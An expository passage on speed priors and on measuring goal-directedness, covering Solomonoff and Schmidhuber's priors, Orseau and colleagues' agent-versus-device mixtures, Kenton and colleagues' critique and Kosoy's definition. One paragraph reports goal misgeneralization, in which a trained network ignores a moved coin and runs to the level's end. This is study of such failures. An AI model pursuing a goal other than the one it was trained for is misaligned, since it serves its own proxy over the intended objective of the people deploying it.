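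Whether *Kt* counts time too lightly depends on what it is meant to measure. Universal search has to try many programs because the right one isn't known in advance, and an extra bit of program length lengthens the search by the same factor as a doubling of running time. *Kt* therefore seems a good measure of how hard it is to find a description of some behavior starting from nothing. An observer who already has the description still has to run it, which takes *t* steps, while *Kt* adds only log₂ *t*. In the rook endgame the difference hardly matters, because a laptop gets through 10^8 steps in a fraction of a second. For perfect play from the opening position, the running time is enormous, but *Kt* adds only a few hundred bits for it.

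KT comes closer to what such an observer cares about, but it doesn't always favor tables. A planner beats a table under KT if it needs fewer steps to choose one move than the table needs bits to store all of them. In the rook endgame, the table has only 1.3 million bits, so it beats a planner that takes 10^8 steps. In full chess, suppose a program of 100 million bits plays well but not perfectly, using 10^12 steps for each move. Its policy covers the same 4.8 × 10^44 positions as perfect play, so a plain table of that policy would again have about 2.4 × 10^45 bits, while the program scores about 10^12 under KT.

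## Two programs for one sequence: priors that favor fast explanations

The complexity measures so far rank descriptions from simplest to most complex. To predict what a system will do next, an observer also needs to know how much to believe each description, because several can fit the record equally well but imply different futures. A *prior* divides belief among explanations before any data come in. We can turn a complexity measure into a prior by giving an explanation with a complexity of *c* bits a weight of 2^−*c*, so that each extra bit halves the weight.

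### Solomonoff's prior

Ray Solomonoff did this with program length in the 1960s. Imagine feeding a universal computer with coin tosses where it expects a program. The *Solomonoff prior* *M*(*x*) is the probability that the output begins with the string *x*. The chance that the tosses spell out a particular program *p* is 2^−|*p*|, so

*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^−|*p*|, summed over the programs *p* whose output begins with *x*.

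The computer reads its bits one at a time, and a program for *x* ends with the last bit the computer reads before it has printed *x*. No such program is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum from exceeding 1. To predict whether a 1 follows *x*, the observer divides *M*(*x*1) by *M*(*x*).

Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, explains why this works with a small-scale version. Take 1,000 commercial programs that forecast the stock market and add up their predicted probabilities, each with a fixed weight. If one program is close to the truth, you should still get rich without knowing which one it is. With equal weights, the mixture gives every outcome at least a thousandth of the probability that the best program gives it. Its total log loss therefore exceeds that program's by at most log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, however long the record gets. Solomonoff's mixture contains every computable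 probability distribution. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), its loss exceeds any rival machine's by at most the length of the shortest program that makes the universal computer imitate that rival. As with *K*, this length depends on the choice of universal computer.

No program can compute *M* or *K*, but one can keep improving an estimate of *M*. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes a procedure that runs all programs side by side. Whenever a program needs another bit, the procedure splits it into a copy that reads 0 and a copy that reads 1, and gives each copy half of the program's time. A slow program takes longer to contribute to the estimate, but its slowness doesn't reduce its weight.

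In *The Speed Prior* (2002), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber objected that *M* assigns high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute.

### Running every program in phases

Schmidhuber's alternative grew out of a question about efficiency. In 2000, Schmidhuber, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, asked for the quickest way to compute all computable strings at once. Listing every string in order of length is hopeless, since it takes about *n* × 2^*n* steps to reach a string of *n* ones. His answer, an algorithm called FAST, is Levin's universal search without the checking of solutions. It works in phases. In phase *i*, it runs every program *p* of length at most *i* for 2^(*i*−|*p*|) steps:

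- In phase 1, the two 1-bit programs run for one step each.
- In phase 2, the 1-bit programs run for two steps each and the four 2-bit programs for one step.
- In phase 3, the 1-bit programs run for four steps, the 2-bit programs for two and the eight 3-bit programs for one.

In phase *i*, the programs of each length together take 2^*i* steps, so the whole phase takes *i* × 2^*i* steps, or 2, 8 and 24 in the first three phases. FAST restarts every program in each phase, which wastes little because each phase takes more than twice as long as the one before. A program that needs *t* steps first finishes in the phase whose number is its score under *Kt*, |*p*| + log₂ *t*, rounded up.

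Like universal search, FAST produces each string as quickly as the fastest program for that string would, up to a constant factor that can be huge.

Schmidhuber turned the schedule into a prior. Since each phase uses roughly twice the resources of the last, he gave phase *i* half the weight of phase *i* − 1. Within a phase, programs count by their length, as they do for Solomonoff:

*S*_Fast(*x*) = Σᵢ 2^−*i* × Σ 2^−|*p*|, where the inner sum runs over the programs that produce *x* in phase *i*.

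*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) describes an imaginary monkey at a keyboard that has to type a limit on a program's running time before typing the program itself. If the program doesn't halt within that limit, the output is empty.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proposed a variant that uses *Kt* directly. Each program's weight is 2 to the power of minus its *Kt* cost, which gives

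*S*_Kt(*x*) = Σ 2^−|*p*| / *t*(*p*, *x*).

They also showed that, up to a constant factor, one can rewrite Schmidhuber's prior in the same form:

*S*_Fast(*x*) ≈ Σ 2^−2|*p*| / *t*(*p*, *x*).

The formulas differ only in the 2 in front of the program's length.

### Two programs, opposite verdicts

Suppose that two programs print the same sequence. Program A is 20 bits long and takes 2^30 (about a billion) steps. Program B is 40 bits long and takes 2^8 = 256 steps. A is like a goal-plus-planner description, and B is like a table.

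| | Program A | Program B | Larger weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 20 bits | 40 bits | |
| Running time | 2^30 steps | 2^8 steps | |
| First finishes in phase | 50 | 48 | |
| Solomonoff: 2^−\|*p*\| | 2^−20 | 2^−40 | A, by 2^20 |
| *S*_Kt: 2^−\|*p*\| / *t* | 2^−50 | 2^−48 | B, by 4 |
| *S*_Fast: 2^−2\|*p*\| / *t* | 2^−70 | 2^−88 | A, by 2^18 |

*S*_Kt and *S*_Fast are both called speed priors, but *S*_Kt favors B and *S*_Fast favors A. The monkey must type 50 bits to set a time limit long enough for A, because A first finishes in phase 50. Twenty of those bits are needed only because FAST gives long programs less time. The monkey must then type the 20 bits of A itself, for a total of 70. B takes 48 bits for the limit and 40 for the program, for a total of 88. Schmidhuber's prior therefore counts length twice, once in the time limit and once in the program.

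B is 20 bits longer than A but runs 2^22 times as fast. Under *S*_Kt, halving the running time makes up for one extra bit of program length, so B needs a speedup of 2^20 to match A, and *S*_Kt favors B. Under *S*_Fast, making up for one extra bit takes a fourfold speedup, so B would need a speedup of 2^40, and *S*_Fast favors A. *S*_Fast, the original speed prior, is therefore more lenient toward slow programs, because each doubling of running time counts as much as half a bit of program length, compared with one bit under *S*_Kt.

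This leniency helps goal-plus-planner descriptions. In the rook endgame, the generator outweighs the table by a factor of about 2^1,300,000 under *S*_Kt and about 2^2,600,000 under *S*_Fast, because *S*_Fast counts the table's length twice.

The two-bit advantage under *S*_Kt in the example could easily disappear on another universal computer. Switching computers could change the running times as well as the lengths, because Filan and colleagues require only that one machine simulate another with at most a polynomial slowdown.

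Suppose that A and B agree on the sequence so far but disagree about the next symbol, and ignore all other programs. An observer who uses *S*_Kt gives B's symbol an 80 percent chance, while one who uses *S*_Fast gives odds of about 262,000 to 1 in favor of A's. In 2000, Schmidhuber advised predicting the continuation with the lowest *Kt*, which here is B's, so his advice conflicts with his own prior, *S*_Fast. He derived the advice for the limit of very long observations, where the two can agree again.

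A strict time limit is another way to account for speed. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* defines such a prior, which runs a universal machine on random bits for at most *t* steps. With a limit of 2^20 steps, A never finishes and only B counts. With a limit of 2^31, both finish and the prior favors A by about a million to one, so the answer depends on the limit, as in the rook endgame. Schmidhuber thought that even the usual polynomial time bounds were somewhat arbitrary. A speed prior avoids having to choose a limit by reducing a program's weight gradually as its running time grows.

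### What the theorems guarantee

Filan and colleagues say that *S*_Fast and *S*_Kt are the only distributions they know of with both properties that justify the name "speed prior".

The strings that no program can compute within *t* steps have a total weight of at most 1/*t*. For *S*_Kt, this is because every program for such a string takes more than *t* steps and so contributes less than 2^−|*p*| / *t*. The terms 2^−|*p*| add up to at most 1. A string with even one program that finishes within *t* steps isn't in this group, however many slower programs it has.

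The other property concerns the limit of long sequences. Suppose that some program prints the first *n* symbols of a sequence within *f*(*n*) steps, and that *g*(*n*) grows faster than *f*(*n*). As *n* increases, the share of the weight from programs that need at least *g*(*n*) steps approaches zero. As a finite example, let A now take *n*² steps to print *n* symbols and let B take *n*, with lengths of 20 and 40 bits as before. B outweighs A after about a million symbols under *S*_Kt and after about a trillion under *S*_Fast, but never does under Solomonoff's prior.

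The theorem requires that the slow program keep falling further behind. If A always takes 2^22 times as long as B, the ratio of their weights stays the same, and the difference between the two priors persists however much data arrive.

Filan and colleagues also proved how well one can predict with these priors. Let *μ* be the true probability distribution behind the data, and suppose that a program can calculate *μ*(*x*), at least up to a constant factor, in time polynomial in the length of *x*. Each prediction costs a loss between 0 and 1. If *L* is the total expected loss of someone who knows *μ*, then a predictor that uses *S*_Kt has an expected loss of at most

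*L* + 2*D* + 2√(*L* × *D*),

where *D* grows no faster than log *n*. The logarithm comes from the penalty on time. If the program behind the data needs a polynomial number of steps, dividing its weight by that number costs only a multiple of log *n* bits.

For a deterministic sequence, *L* is zero if correct predictions incur no loss, and the bound then limits the number of mistakes. If a 40-bit program takes *n*² steps to print *n* bits and prints a million bits, the same argument allows at most about 55 mistakes for Solomonoff's predictor, 111 for *S*_Kt and 166 for *S*_Fast, so all three learn the sequence quickly.

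When the data contain real randomness, the proof for *S*_Fast breaks down. A program that prints a particular record of coin tosses has to contain the tosses, and each toss counts twice in *S*_Fast. The best lower bound the method gives for *S*_Fast(*x*) is therefore roughly *μ*(*x*)² rather than the desired *μ*(*x*). For fair coin tosses, the resulting bound on the loss grows in proportion to *n*, which is no guarantee. Filan and colleagues suspected that the theorem is false for *S*_Fast but left the question open, and no later paper seems to have settled it.

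A rough calculation suggests that *S*_Fast could be overconfident. Suppose a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time. If *S*_Fast squares the probabilities, odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1, and the predictor becomes almost 99 percent sure of heads. This wouldn't hurt someone who only has to name the likelier side, but someone who sets odds would lose money. The argument is a heuristic, well short of a proof.

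The same double penalty makes *S*_Fast easier to compute. To approximate either prior, one runs FAST until the programs not yet found have too little weight to matter. After *k* phases, the undiscovered part of *S*_Fast is at most 2^−*k*. For *S*_Kt, Filan and colleagues could only show that it is at most 2/(*k* + 1), because very many long programs might each finish almost as soon as the machine has read them. In the example with A and B, about 70 phases, or around 10^23 steps, bring the remainder below the weight already found under *S*_Fast. Under *S*_Kt the same guarantee takes about 2^49 phases, and the last phase alone would take more than 2^(2^49) steps.

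In general, the method needs time exponential in the length of the string for *S*_Fast and doubly exponential for *S*_Kt. If the string comes from a sequence that some program computes in polynomial time, this drops to polynomial time for *S*_Fast and exponential time for *S*_Kt. These are upper bounds, and faster methods may exist.

Neither prior can be computed in polynomial time for all strings, even approximately. If one could, it would be possible to generate a sequence in polynomial time by always choosing the symbol to which the prior gives the lower probability. A predictor using the prior would get every symbol of this sequence wrong, but by the theorems it makes only about log *n* mistakes on any sequence that can be generated in polynomial time. This argument doesn't apply to Solomonoff's prior only because that prior isn't computable at all.

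*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) restricts the speed prior to programs of a fixed length, because running every program for every amount of time is impractical.

### Why data might be cheap

Solomonoff assumed only that the probabilities of the data are computable, so the data could still be partly random. Schmidhuber assumed that a program generates the whole history of observations without any randomness. He argued in *The New AI* that, if so, the machine running the program plausibly "suffers from a computational resource problem", and data that need a lot of computing should be correspondingly rare.

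His 2000 paper presents this as a story about a "Great Programmer" who runs all possible universes. A programmer with large but limited resources would use FAST, the most efficient method. The inhabitants of a universe can't tell which phase is running, but they can assume that the programmer becomes less willing to continue as the required computation grows, so later phases should be less likely. He gives a more practical reason in a lecture published by Serious Science. Most of the data on your computer took microseconds to compute, some took seconds or hours, and very little took days.

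Limited resources are a reason to give less weight to data that take more computing to produce, but they don't determine how much less. Schmidhuber's rule is that data needing more than *n* units of computing have a total probability of about 1/*n*. It implies that data needing more than a day are 86,400 times rarer than data needing more than a second. This may be roughly true if one counts the files on a home computer, but it looks less accurate if one counts bytes, since a chess enthusiast's endgame tables can fill terabytes with the results of very long computations.

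Schmidhuber also drew conclusions about physics from his prior that show how strong an assumption it is. Radioactive decay would have to follow a fast pseudorandom program, large-scale quantum computers would not work well, and the universe would have at most a 2^−*n* chance of lasting 2^*n* times as long as it has so far. He conceded that one might confirm the claim about decay but could not necessarily refute it within any fixed time.

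### Does the argument cover optimizers?

A system that plans also has limited resources. A chess player has minutes per move, so an explanation in which the player searches every possible game to the end deserves very little belief. The speed priors reduce its weight, but by far too little. No physical computer could search the 10^120 games, yet *S*_Kt penalizes this explanation by only the 399 bits that *Kt* counts for the search, and *S*_Fast by the equivalent of about 200 bits of program.

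The argument is weaker when somebody has already done the computation. People train networks and fill tables because they want the results, and they often use far more computation on them than on ordinary data. Outputs that took a lot of computation can be common among chess moves even if they are rare among all files. An observer who knows that the moves come from a chess program already has reason to expect a lot of computing behind them, so the microseconds of computing behind a typical file are a poor guide to how much went into the moves.

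FAST also starts every program with an empty memory. To reproduce a trained network's moves, a program must either contain the network's weights, which makes it long, or repeat the training, which makes it slow. The network already has its weights when it plays. The speed priors therefore measure the program length and running time needed to produce the moves from an empty memory, not the computation the network does per move.

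Writers on AI safety have used the term "speed prior" more loosely. *Musings on the Speed Prior* applies it to a class of priors, some of which measure the size or depth of a circuit instead of the number of steps a program takes. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* cautions that it isn't clear how directly any of these priors apply to neural networks. One difficulty is that a simple feedforward network does the same amount of arithmetic on every input, so running time can't distinguish a network that plans from one of the same size that only reacts.

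Moving the argument from universes to the things inside them raises a further problem. A Great Programmer who simulates a universe step by step has to compute what every atom does. If the amount of computation depends mainly on how much matter there is, a kilogram of chess computer takes about as much to simulate as a kilogram of rock, and the computer's planning adds nothing to the total. The programmer's limited resources would then favor universes whose physics is easy to compute, but would give no reason to expect the optimizers inside them to behave in ways that take little computation.

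To apply a speed prior to one system's behavior, an observer has to imagine a separate machine that produces this behavior from scratch, and Schmidhuber's argument isn't about that machine. Fast explanations are more useful to the observer because of the observer's limits, but a slow explanation can still be true.

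## A triangle in a grid: testing whether a moving object is an agent

Orseau and colleagues developed a method for calculating, from a system's behavior, the probability that it is an agent rather than a device. They tested it on a triangle that moves around a small grid. The experiments leave out computing time. They include it only when they extend the method to every device that a computer could imitate, where longer computing time counts against a device but not against an agent.

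### Two mixtures

At each step, the system receives an input and gives an output. A device is a function that takes the inputs and outputs so far and gives each possible next output a probability. The observer doesn't know which device the system might be, so she averages over a whole set of them:

*M*_device(*y*) = Σ *w*_*d* × *d*(*y*)

Here *y* is the sequence of outputs in the trajectory, and *d*(*y*) is the probability that device *d* would produce *y* from the same inputs. The weights *w*_*d* sum to 1. Orseau and colleagues call this average a mixture.

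The agent mixture averages over goals. A goal gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and the best action is the one with the highest expected total score, where later scores count for less. An agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The observer doesn't know how error-prone the agent is, so she averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. Suppose that the system had *A* possible actions, that exactly one was best each time, and that it chose the best one in *B* of its *T* moves. The trajectory then has probability

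1 / [ (*T* + 1) × C(*T*, *B*) × (*A* − 1)^(*T* − *B*) ],

where C(*T*, *B*) is the number of ways to choose *B* moves out of *T*. Taking the negative base-2 logarithm turns this into a length in bits. A flawless record of 30 moves takes log₂ 31 ≈ 5 bits. Mistakes make the record longer, because the observer has to specify when they happened and what the system did instead.

Averaging over all goals gives *M*_agent. The observer starts out thinking that agent and device are equally likely, and Bayes' rule then gives

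P(agent) = *M*_agent / (*M*_agent + *M*_device).

### The grid

The triangle can move up, down, left or right unless a wall is in the way. The grid also has one red, one green, one blue and one magenta balloon, each in a fixed place. The triangle has no program of its own because the experimenters choose its moves.

A device sees only the cell ahead of it, in the direction of its last move. That cell can be a wall, be empty or hold one of the four balloons. With four possible last moves, there are 6 × 4 = 24 situations. A device rule assigns one of four moves to each situation, so there are 4^24 rules, or about 2.8 × 10^14, and it takes 48 bits to specify one. The observer can make predictions without going through the rules, by counting the moves made in each situation. A move made *n* times out of *n* in a situation gets probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 4) the next time, which is a quarter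 before any observations and 70 percent after six repetitions.

The observer considers four possible goals, one for each balloon, and gives them equal weight. To find the best moves, the observer uses the *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of a cell by the values of the cells one can reach from it. With a reward of 1 for reaching the balloon and a discount of 10 percent per step, a cell next to the balloon is worth 1, a cell two steps away 0.9, a cell three steps away 0.81, and so on. The calculation works outward from the goal, like backward analysis in the rook endgame. The best move leads to the neighboring cell with the highest value.

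The cognitive scientists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum pointed out in 2009 that people often change goals midway. For one trajectory, Orseau and colleagues therefore used a model in which the agent picks a new goal at step *t* with probability 1/(*t* + 1). Switching to a different balloon at step 20 adds about 6 bits to the description. If the agent never changes goals, allowing for the possibility adds at most log₂(*T* + 1) bits over *T* steps.

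### Six trajectories

Orseau and colleagues report natural logarithms. Here are their results in bits, with the odds that follow from them:

| Trajectory | Device mixture | Agent mixture | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 | device, 300 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | agent, 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon by a long detour, 66 steps | 120.5 | 103.9 | agent, 100,000 to 1 |
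| Turning whenever a wall is ahead | 29.0 | 65.7 | device, 10^11 to 1 |
| Changing balloons midway, goal changes allowed | 93.0 | 43.7 | agent, 7 × 10^14 to 1 |
| The same trajectory, goal changes not allowed | 93.0 | 132.9 | device, 10^12 to 1 |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 | device, 12 to 1 |

Guessing each move at random takes 2 bits, which gives a baseline for each row. For the 25 steps in circles, the baseline is 50 bits. The device mixture needs about half as many, because a triangle going around in a small circle keeps meeting the same four situations. The agent mixture does slightly worse than guessing, since no balloon explains the moves.

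On the way to the magenta balloon, the triangle always makes a best move, so the agent mixture needs few bits. The device mixture needs only about 10 bits more, because a direct route is also fairly easy to describe as a set of reactions.

The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. Each step away from the balloon requires another to make up for it, so the triangle moved away 15 times and toward the balloon 51 times. Specifying which 15 moves were mistakes takes about 48 bits, and specifying their directions takes up to 24 more. The agent mixture still scores better because the balloon is hard to reach and few simple reactions would lead the triangle there.

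As this trajectory shows, the method treats every mistake as a random slip and counts it as evidence against the goal. The post *Goal-directedness* illustrates the problem with a wasp that drowns in a sugar-water trap. The wasp presumably wants sugar, but "it wants to end up in the trap" fits its flight better. The formula above gives an idea of how much better. Suppose the wasp makes 20 moves on a grid, all of them best moves for reaching the trap, and 10 of them are mistakes for a wasp that wants to carry food home. Explaining the moves takes about 4 bits if the wasp wants the trap and about 38 if it wants the food, so the trap is favored by ten billion to one. Similarly, a chess player who usually loses to a stronger one may look as if he is trying to lose.

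The wasp would still count as an agent, though, as long as the trap is on the list of goals. The observer would just get its goal wrong. If the trap isn't on the list, she can only describe the wasp as an agent that makes many mistakes, and she may then classify it as a device.

The post proposes adding the wasp's limitations to the explanation. The wasp wants to bring food to its nest, but its world model overestimates its chance of getting out of the trap. This takes a few more bits and predicts the flight much better. But a detailed enough account of limitations can predict the behavior with any goal, or with none. The post conjectures that an explanation can fit any behavior if just one part of it is complicated enough, whether that is the goal, the world model or the limits on knowledge or reasoning. The observer therefore has to count the bits for the limitations too.

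It matters in practice whether an agent is mistaken or has a different goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the network generally ignored it and ran to the right end, avoiding obstacles along the way. They call this goal misgeneralization, and define it as behavior that earns low reward but whose trajectories have, on average, a higher probability under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. The team, which included Orseau, checked the definition by calculating both mixtures in a grid world.

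In the trajectory along the walls, "turn when there is a wall ahead" predicts almost everything. Orseau and colleagues mention that one might be tempted to say the triangle wants to avoid walls, and that this seems less agent-like once one knows the simple rule. But avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals, so the agent mixture had no chance to use it. (The posterior they print for this trajectory implies odds of only 30 million to 1, which doesn't match their own likelihoods. It favors a device either way.)

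When the triangle changes balloons midway, the result depends on whether the observer allows for such changes. If not, the trajectory looks like a very bad attempt to reach a single balloon, and the device explanation is better by 40 bits. Allowing for them makes the agent explanation better by 49 bits. On the 100 random moves, both mixtures do slightly worse than guessing, and the 92 percent probability of a device means only that the device mixture uses fewer bits than the agent mixture.

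*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, and that these measures indicate only how well a formal model fits a system. The grid example supports this, since allowing for goal changes in the model shifted the odds by a factor of almost 10^27. Orseau and colleagues would probably not object, since they call their probability subjective and say it reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

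### A mouse and a rock

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, raise two objections to the method. If a system makes a single choice between two options, its behavior is already too short for a goal to compress. The method also uses only a system's behavior, so it may count an accident as purposeful. Their example is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, which is optimal for stopping the water but isn't trying to stop it.

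Their own mouse example shows how serious the first objection is. A mouse sits in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so a mouse that wants cheese should go right. Suppose it does so 1,000 times in a row. A device here has one situation and two actions, and the device mixture gives this record a probability of 1/1,001. The agent mixture gives it the same probability. The two formulas agree on every possible record, so the probability that the mouse is an agent stays at 50 percent however long we watch it.

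The rock is less of a problem because the method also compares the goal explanation with a device explanation. "It stays where it is" is at least as short as "it wants to stop the water", so the observer has no reason to prefer the goal.

For Kenton and colleagues, a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. If they moved the cheese and let the mouse find out, it would start going left, whereas the rock wouldn't change if the pipe became wider. This test requires experiments, while the observer of the triangle only watches. But she could watch a grid where someone keeps moving the balloons. If the triangle always headed for the magenta one, its route would keep changing, and a device that sees only one cell ahead would predict it badly. So the objection concerns the choice of trajectories as much as the method.

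The definition also implies that a thermostat isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if someone rewired its heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues say the same about a network whose training has ended. The goal-directedness is then largely in the precomputation, which someone observing a single trajectory doesn't see.

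### Time for devices only

A device that sees one cell and remembers one move is very limited. To cover all computable devices, Orseau and colleagues consider using Solomonoff's prior. Some of these devices contain a planner, which limits how many bits an observer can save by calling a system an agent. If the planner and the environment model take *L* bits together, then for any trajectory

*M*_device ≥ 2^−*L* × *M*_agent.

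The odds in favor of an agent can therefore never exceed 2^*L*, however long the observer watches. If the system really does plan, the odds approach this limit once the record is long enough for the planner to outperform every table. The agent mixture then leads by *L* bits because the length of the planner and the model isn't counted against it. If that length were counted on both sides, the lead would disappear.

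This is why Orseau and colleagues use the speed prior, which penalizes a device for the time its planner takes. But the agent mixture uses the best moves from the Bellman equation without counting the time needed to find them. Their estimate of their method's running time also leaves out this step.

But leaving out the time for agents creates a new problem, which they noticed themselves, because anything that runs long enough would look like an agent. Take any device program *d* and turn it, as Armstrong and Mindermann do, into the goal "do what *d* does", which might take 20 more bits. If *d* runs for *t* steps, a speed prior adds log₂ *t* bits to the device and nothing to the goal. The goal therefore has the lower total once *t* exceeds 2^20, or about a million steps. A thermostat that takes a reading every second needs at least one step for each reading, so after just over 12 days it would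 count as an agent whose goal is to do what a thermostat does.

McGregor, who also co-wrote *Agents and Devices*, proves a general version of this with timorl and Virgo in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024). For every deterministic policy, there is some combination of a goal and an environment for which it is the only optimal policy, because one can always suppose that the system believes it will lose all chance of success unless it does exactly what it does. They regard this as a challenge for any attempt to recognize agents by their behavior, and the technical companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether one can tell agents from non-agents this way even in principle. However, the theorem doesn't take into account how long a description is or how slowly it runs. A prior can still count such goals as worse explanations, so much depends on choosing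 the right prior.

### Counting the goal's length twice

To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing the agent explanation, for example by weighting a goal of length ℓ(*u*) by 2^−2ℓ(*u*) instead of 2^−ℓ(*u*). They offer this in one sentence and don't derive or test it.

Consider a device program of 100 bits that runs for 2^50 steps in total, say a billion steps for each of a million moves. The goal "do what *d* does" then has 120 bits. Here are the totals under four ways of counting:

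| What counts | Device | "Do what *d* does" | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, plus time for devices only | 150 | 120 | goal |
| The same, with the goal's length doubled | 150 | 240 | device |
| The same, with the device's length doubled too | 250 | 240 | goal |
| Length and time for both, nothing doubled | 150 | 170 | device |

Doubling the goal's length works in the second row. In the third row, the observer uses Schmidhuber's original speed prior for devices, which already counts a program's length twice. Doubling the length of goals then only restores the balance in length, and time still counts only for devices. Orseau and colleagues cite both Schmidhuber and Filan and colleagues for the speed prior without saying which version they mean, but their suggestion works well only with Filan and colleagues' version.

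A more basic objection is that a goal's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to plan for. Doubling the length of a 100-bit goal adds 100 bits, which is what *Kt* would add for 2^100 steps of planning. The goals in a king and rook against king endgame and in a full game of chess take about as long to state, since each is some version of "give checkmate". But the backward analysis for the endgame takes about 2^27 steps, while searching all games of chess takes about 2^399. As a stand-in for planning time, a 100-bit penalty is therefore far too high for the endgame and far too low for the full game.

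Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, write the weight as 2^−λℓ(*u*), where λ is any constant, and call it a speed prior, though it doesn't include running time. With λ = 2 it is the weight that Orseau and colleagues suggest, but the formula gives no reason to choose 2 over 1.5 or 3. The weight makes more sense as a stronger preference for short goals. One may well want that preference, because a goal as long as the behavior explains nothing, but then the weight should be defended on those grounds.

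### Time for both

The alternative in the last row of the table is to count time for agents too. The goal "do what *d* does" requires running *d*, so both totals rise by 50 bits and the device keeps its 20-bit lead. If the planner ran *d* once for each of four possible moves, the device would lead by 22 bits. With this method, a thermostat is still classified as a device no matter how long it runs, and no doubling is needed.

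Counting time for both also means that the speed prior no longer separates agents from devices. If an agent's planning takes *t* steps, a device program containing the same planner also takes about *t* steps, apart from some slowdown if one machine has to simulate another. The time penalties nearly cancel, so the agent's lead is again about the length of the planner and the model. Time can still help the observer choose between a program that plans and one that only reacts, as in the rook endgame. But then both kinds of program belong to the same set, and she needs some way to tell which of them contain a planner.

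Planning is easy in the grid, but counting time for both the agent and the device would still matter. Suppose the grid has 200 cells and the planner goes over all of them 50 times, checking four moves per cell. This takes 40,000 steps and adds about 15 bits under *Kt*, while the device needs perhaps 100 steps and adds about 7. On the trip to the magenta balloon, the agent's lead would shrink from 10 bits to about 1, and the odds from 940 to 1 to about 2 to 1. A better planner that works outward from the balloon and visits each cell once needs about 800 steps, which would leave the odds at more than 100 to 1. With a penalty of one bit per step, even the better planner adds 800 bits, and all six trajectories would count as the work of a device.

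The length of the map could have the same effect. Recording whether each of the 200 cells is a wall takes up to 200 bits, four times the agent's largest lead in the experiments. An observer who already has the map doesn't need to count its length, and one who watches the triangle make many trips can spread that length over them.

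## Kosoy's proposal: a goal counts when the policy serving it is costly to find

Orseau and colleagues compare how well a system fits the description of an agent with how well it fits that of a device. If both sides include computing time, it nearly cancels out. Vanessa Kosoy, who is working on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, instead compares the cost of stating a goal with the lowest cost of any policy that serves the goal as well as the policy in question. The planner's computing time counts only toward the policy's cost, so it doesn't cancel. On her account, a policy is goal-directed when some goal has a low cost to state but every policy that serves it as well has a high cost.

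### Why length alone isn't enough

Kosoy asks whether one can tell from a policy alone that it is goal-directed. Being optimal for some goal and some beliefs isn't enough, because every policy passes that test if the goal or the beliefs are contrived to fit it.

An obvious repair is to require the goal and the beliefs to be much simpler than the policy, but this needs a measure other than Kolmogorov complexity, because the *K* of the best policy exceeds that of its goal and beliefs by at most about the length of a planner. Kosoy therefore looked for a measure that assigns higher complexity to a policy that takes a lot of computation to find.

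### A price for each resource

Kosoy splits a policy into two stages. A program runs once and writes out a circuit, which is a fixed arrangement of logic gates. At every step, the circuit takes in the latest observation and the contents of its memory, and it gives out an action and an updated memory. She likens running the program to training a neural network and running the circuit to using it. The cost *C* has five parts:

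- the length of the program in bits
- the size of the circuit, which stands for computing time per step
- the space the circuit needs, which is its depth or the number of bits in its memory, whichever is larger
- the time the program takes to write out the circuit (precomputation time)
- the space the program needs while doing so (precomputation space)

*C* is a weighted sum of these. It uses the logarithms of circuit size and precomputation time, so that searching through all settings of *n* bits adds about as much to *C* as storing *n* bits. The two kinds of space enter the sum directly. Kosoy suggests fixing the weight of length at 1 and leaves the other weights open. Some of them may be zero.

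The penalty grows linearly with memory but only logarithmically with time, so even a small penalty per bit can change which program has the lowest total. Backward analysis of the rook endgame has to keep a value for about 520,000 positions, or 2.6 million bits if each value takes 5 bits. At 0.01 per bit, this adds 26,000 to the total. Searching forward from each position needs hardly any memory but takes around 2^138 steps, which adds only 138 if each doubling of time adds 1. The forward search would therefore have a much lower total, though no computer could ever finish it.

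A goal's complexity is measured in the same units. A program for a goal outputs circuits that track what has happened and give a reward at each step. Kosoy's definition relies on the fact that finding the behavior that earns the most reward can be very hard, though working out how much reward a given behavior earns is often easy.

### The definition

Let *U* be a utility function, which scores whole histories of actions and observations, and let *ζ* be a prior over environments, which represents what the system believes about its surroundings. A policy *π* has goal-directed intelligence of at least *g*, where *g* is a positive number, if there are some *U* and *ζ* such that every policy *π*′ with at least as much expected utility as *π* satisfies

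*C*(*π*′) ≥ complexity of *ζ* + *C*(*U*) + *g*.

Suppose the prior has a complexity of 200, the goal 300, and the least complex policy that does as well as *π* 1,500. Then *g* is 1,500 − 200 − 300 = 1,000. If the system itself runs a wasteful program with a complexity of 5,000, *g* is still 1,000, because the calculation uses the least complex policy that does as well. If somebody finds an equally good policy with a complexity of 700, *g* for this goal drops to 200. The value for the policy is the highest *g* across all combinations of goal and prior.

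The policy *π* always does as well as itself, so *g* can't exceed *C*(*π*). For a system that presses the same button forever, *C*(*π*) is perhaps 30, so *g* is at most 30. A table of a million random actions has a high *C*(*π*) but also a low *g*. A simple policy would probably serve any short goal as well as the table does, and a goal that requires the table's actions has to contain the table, which makes the goal long.

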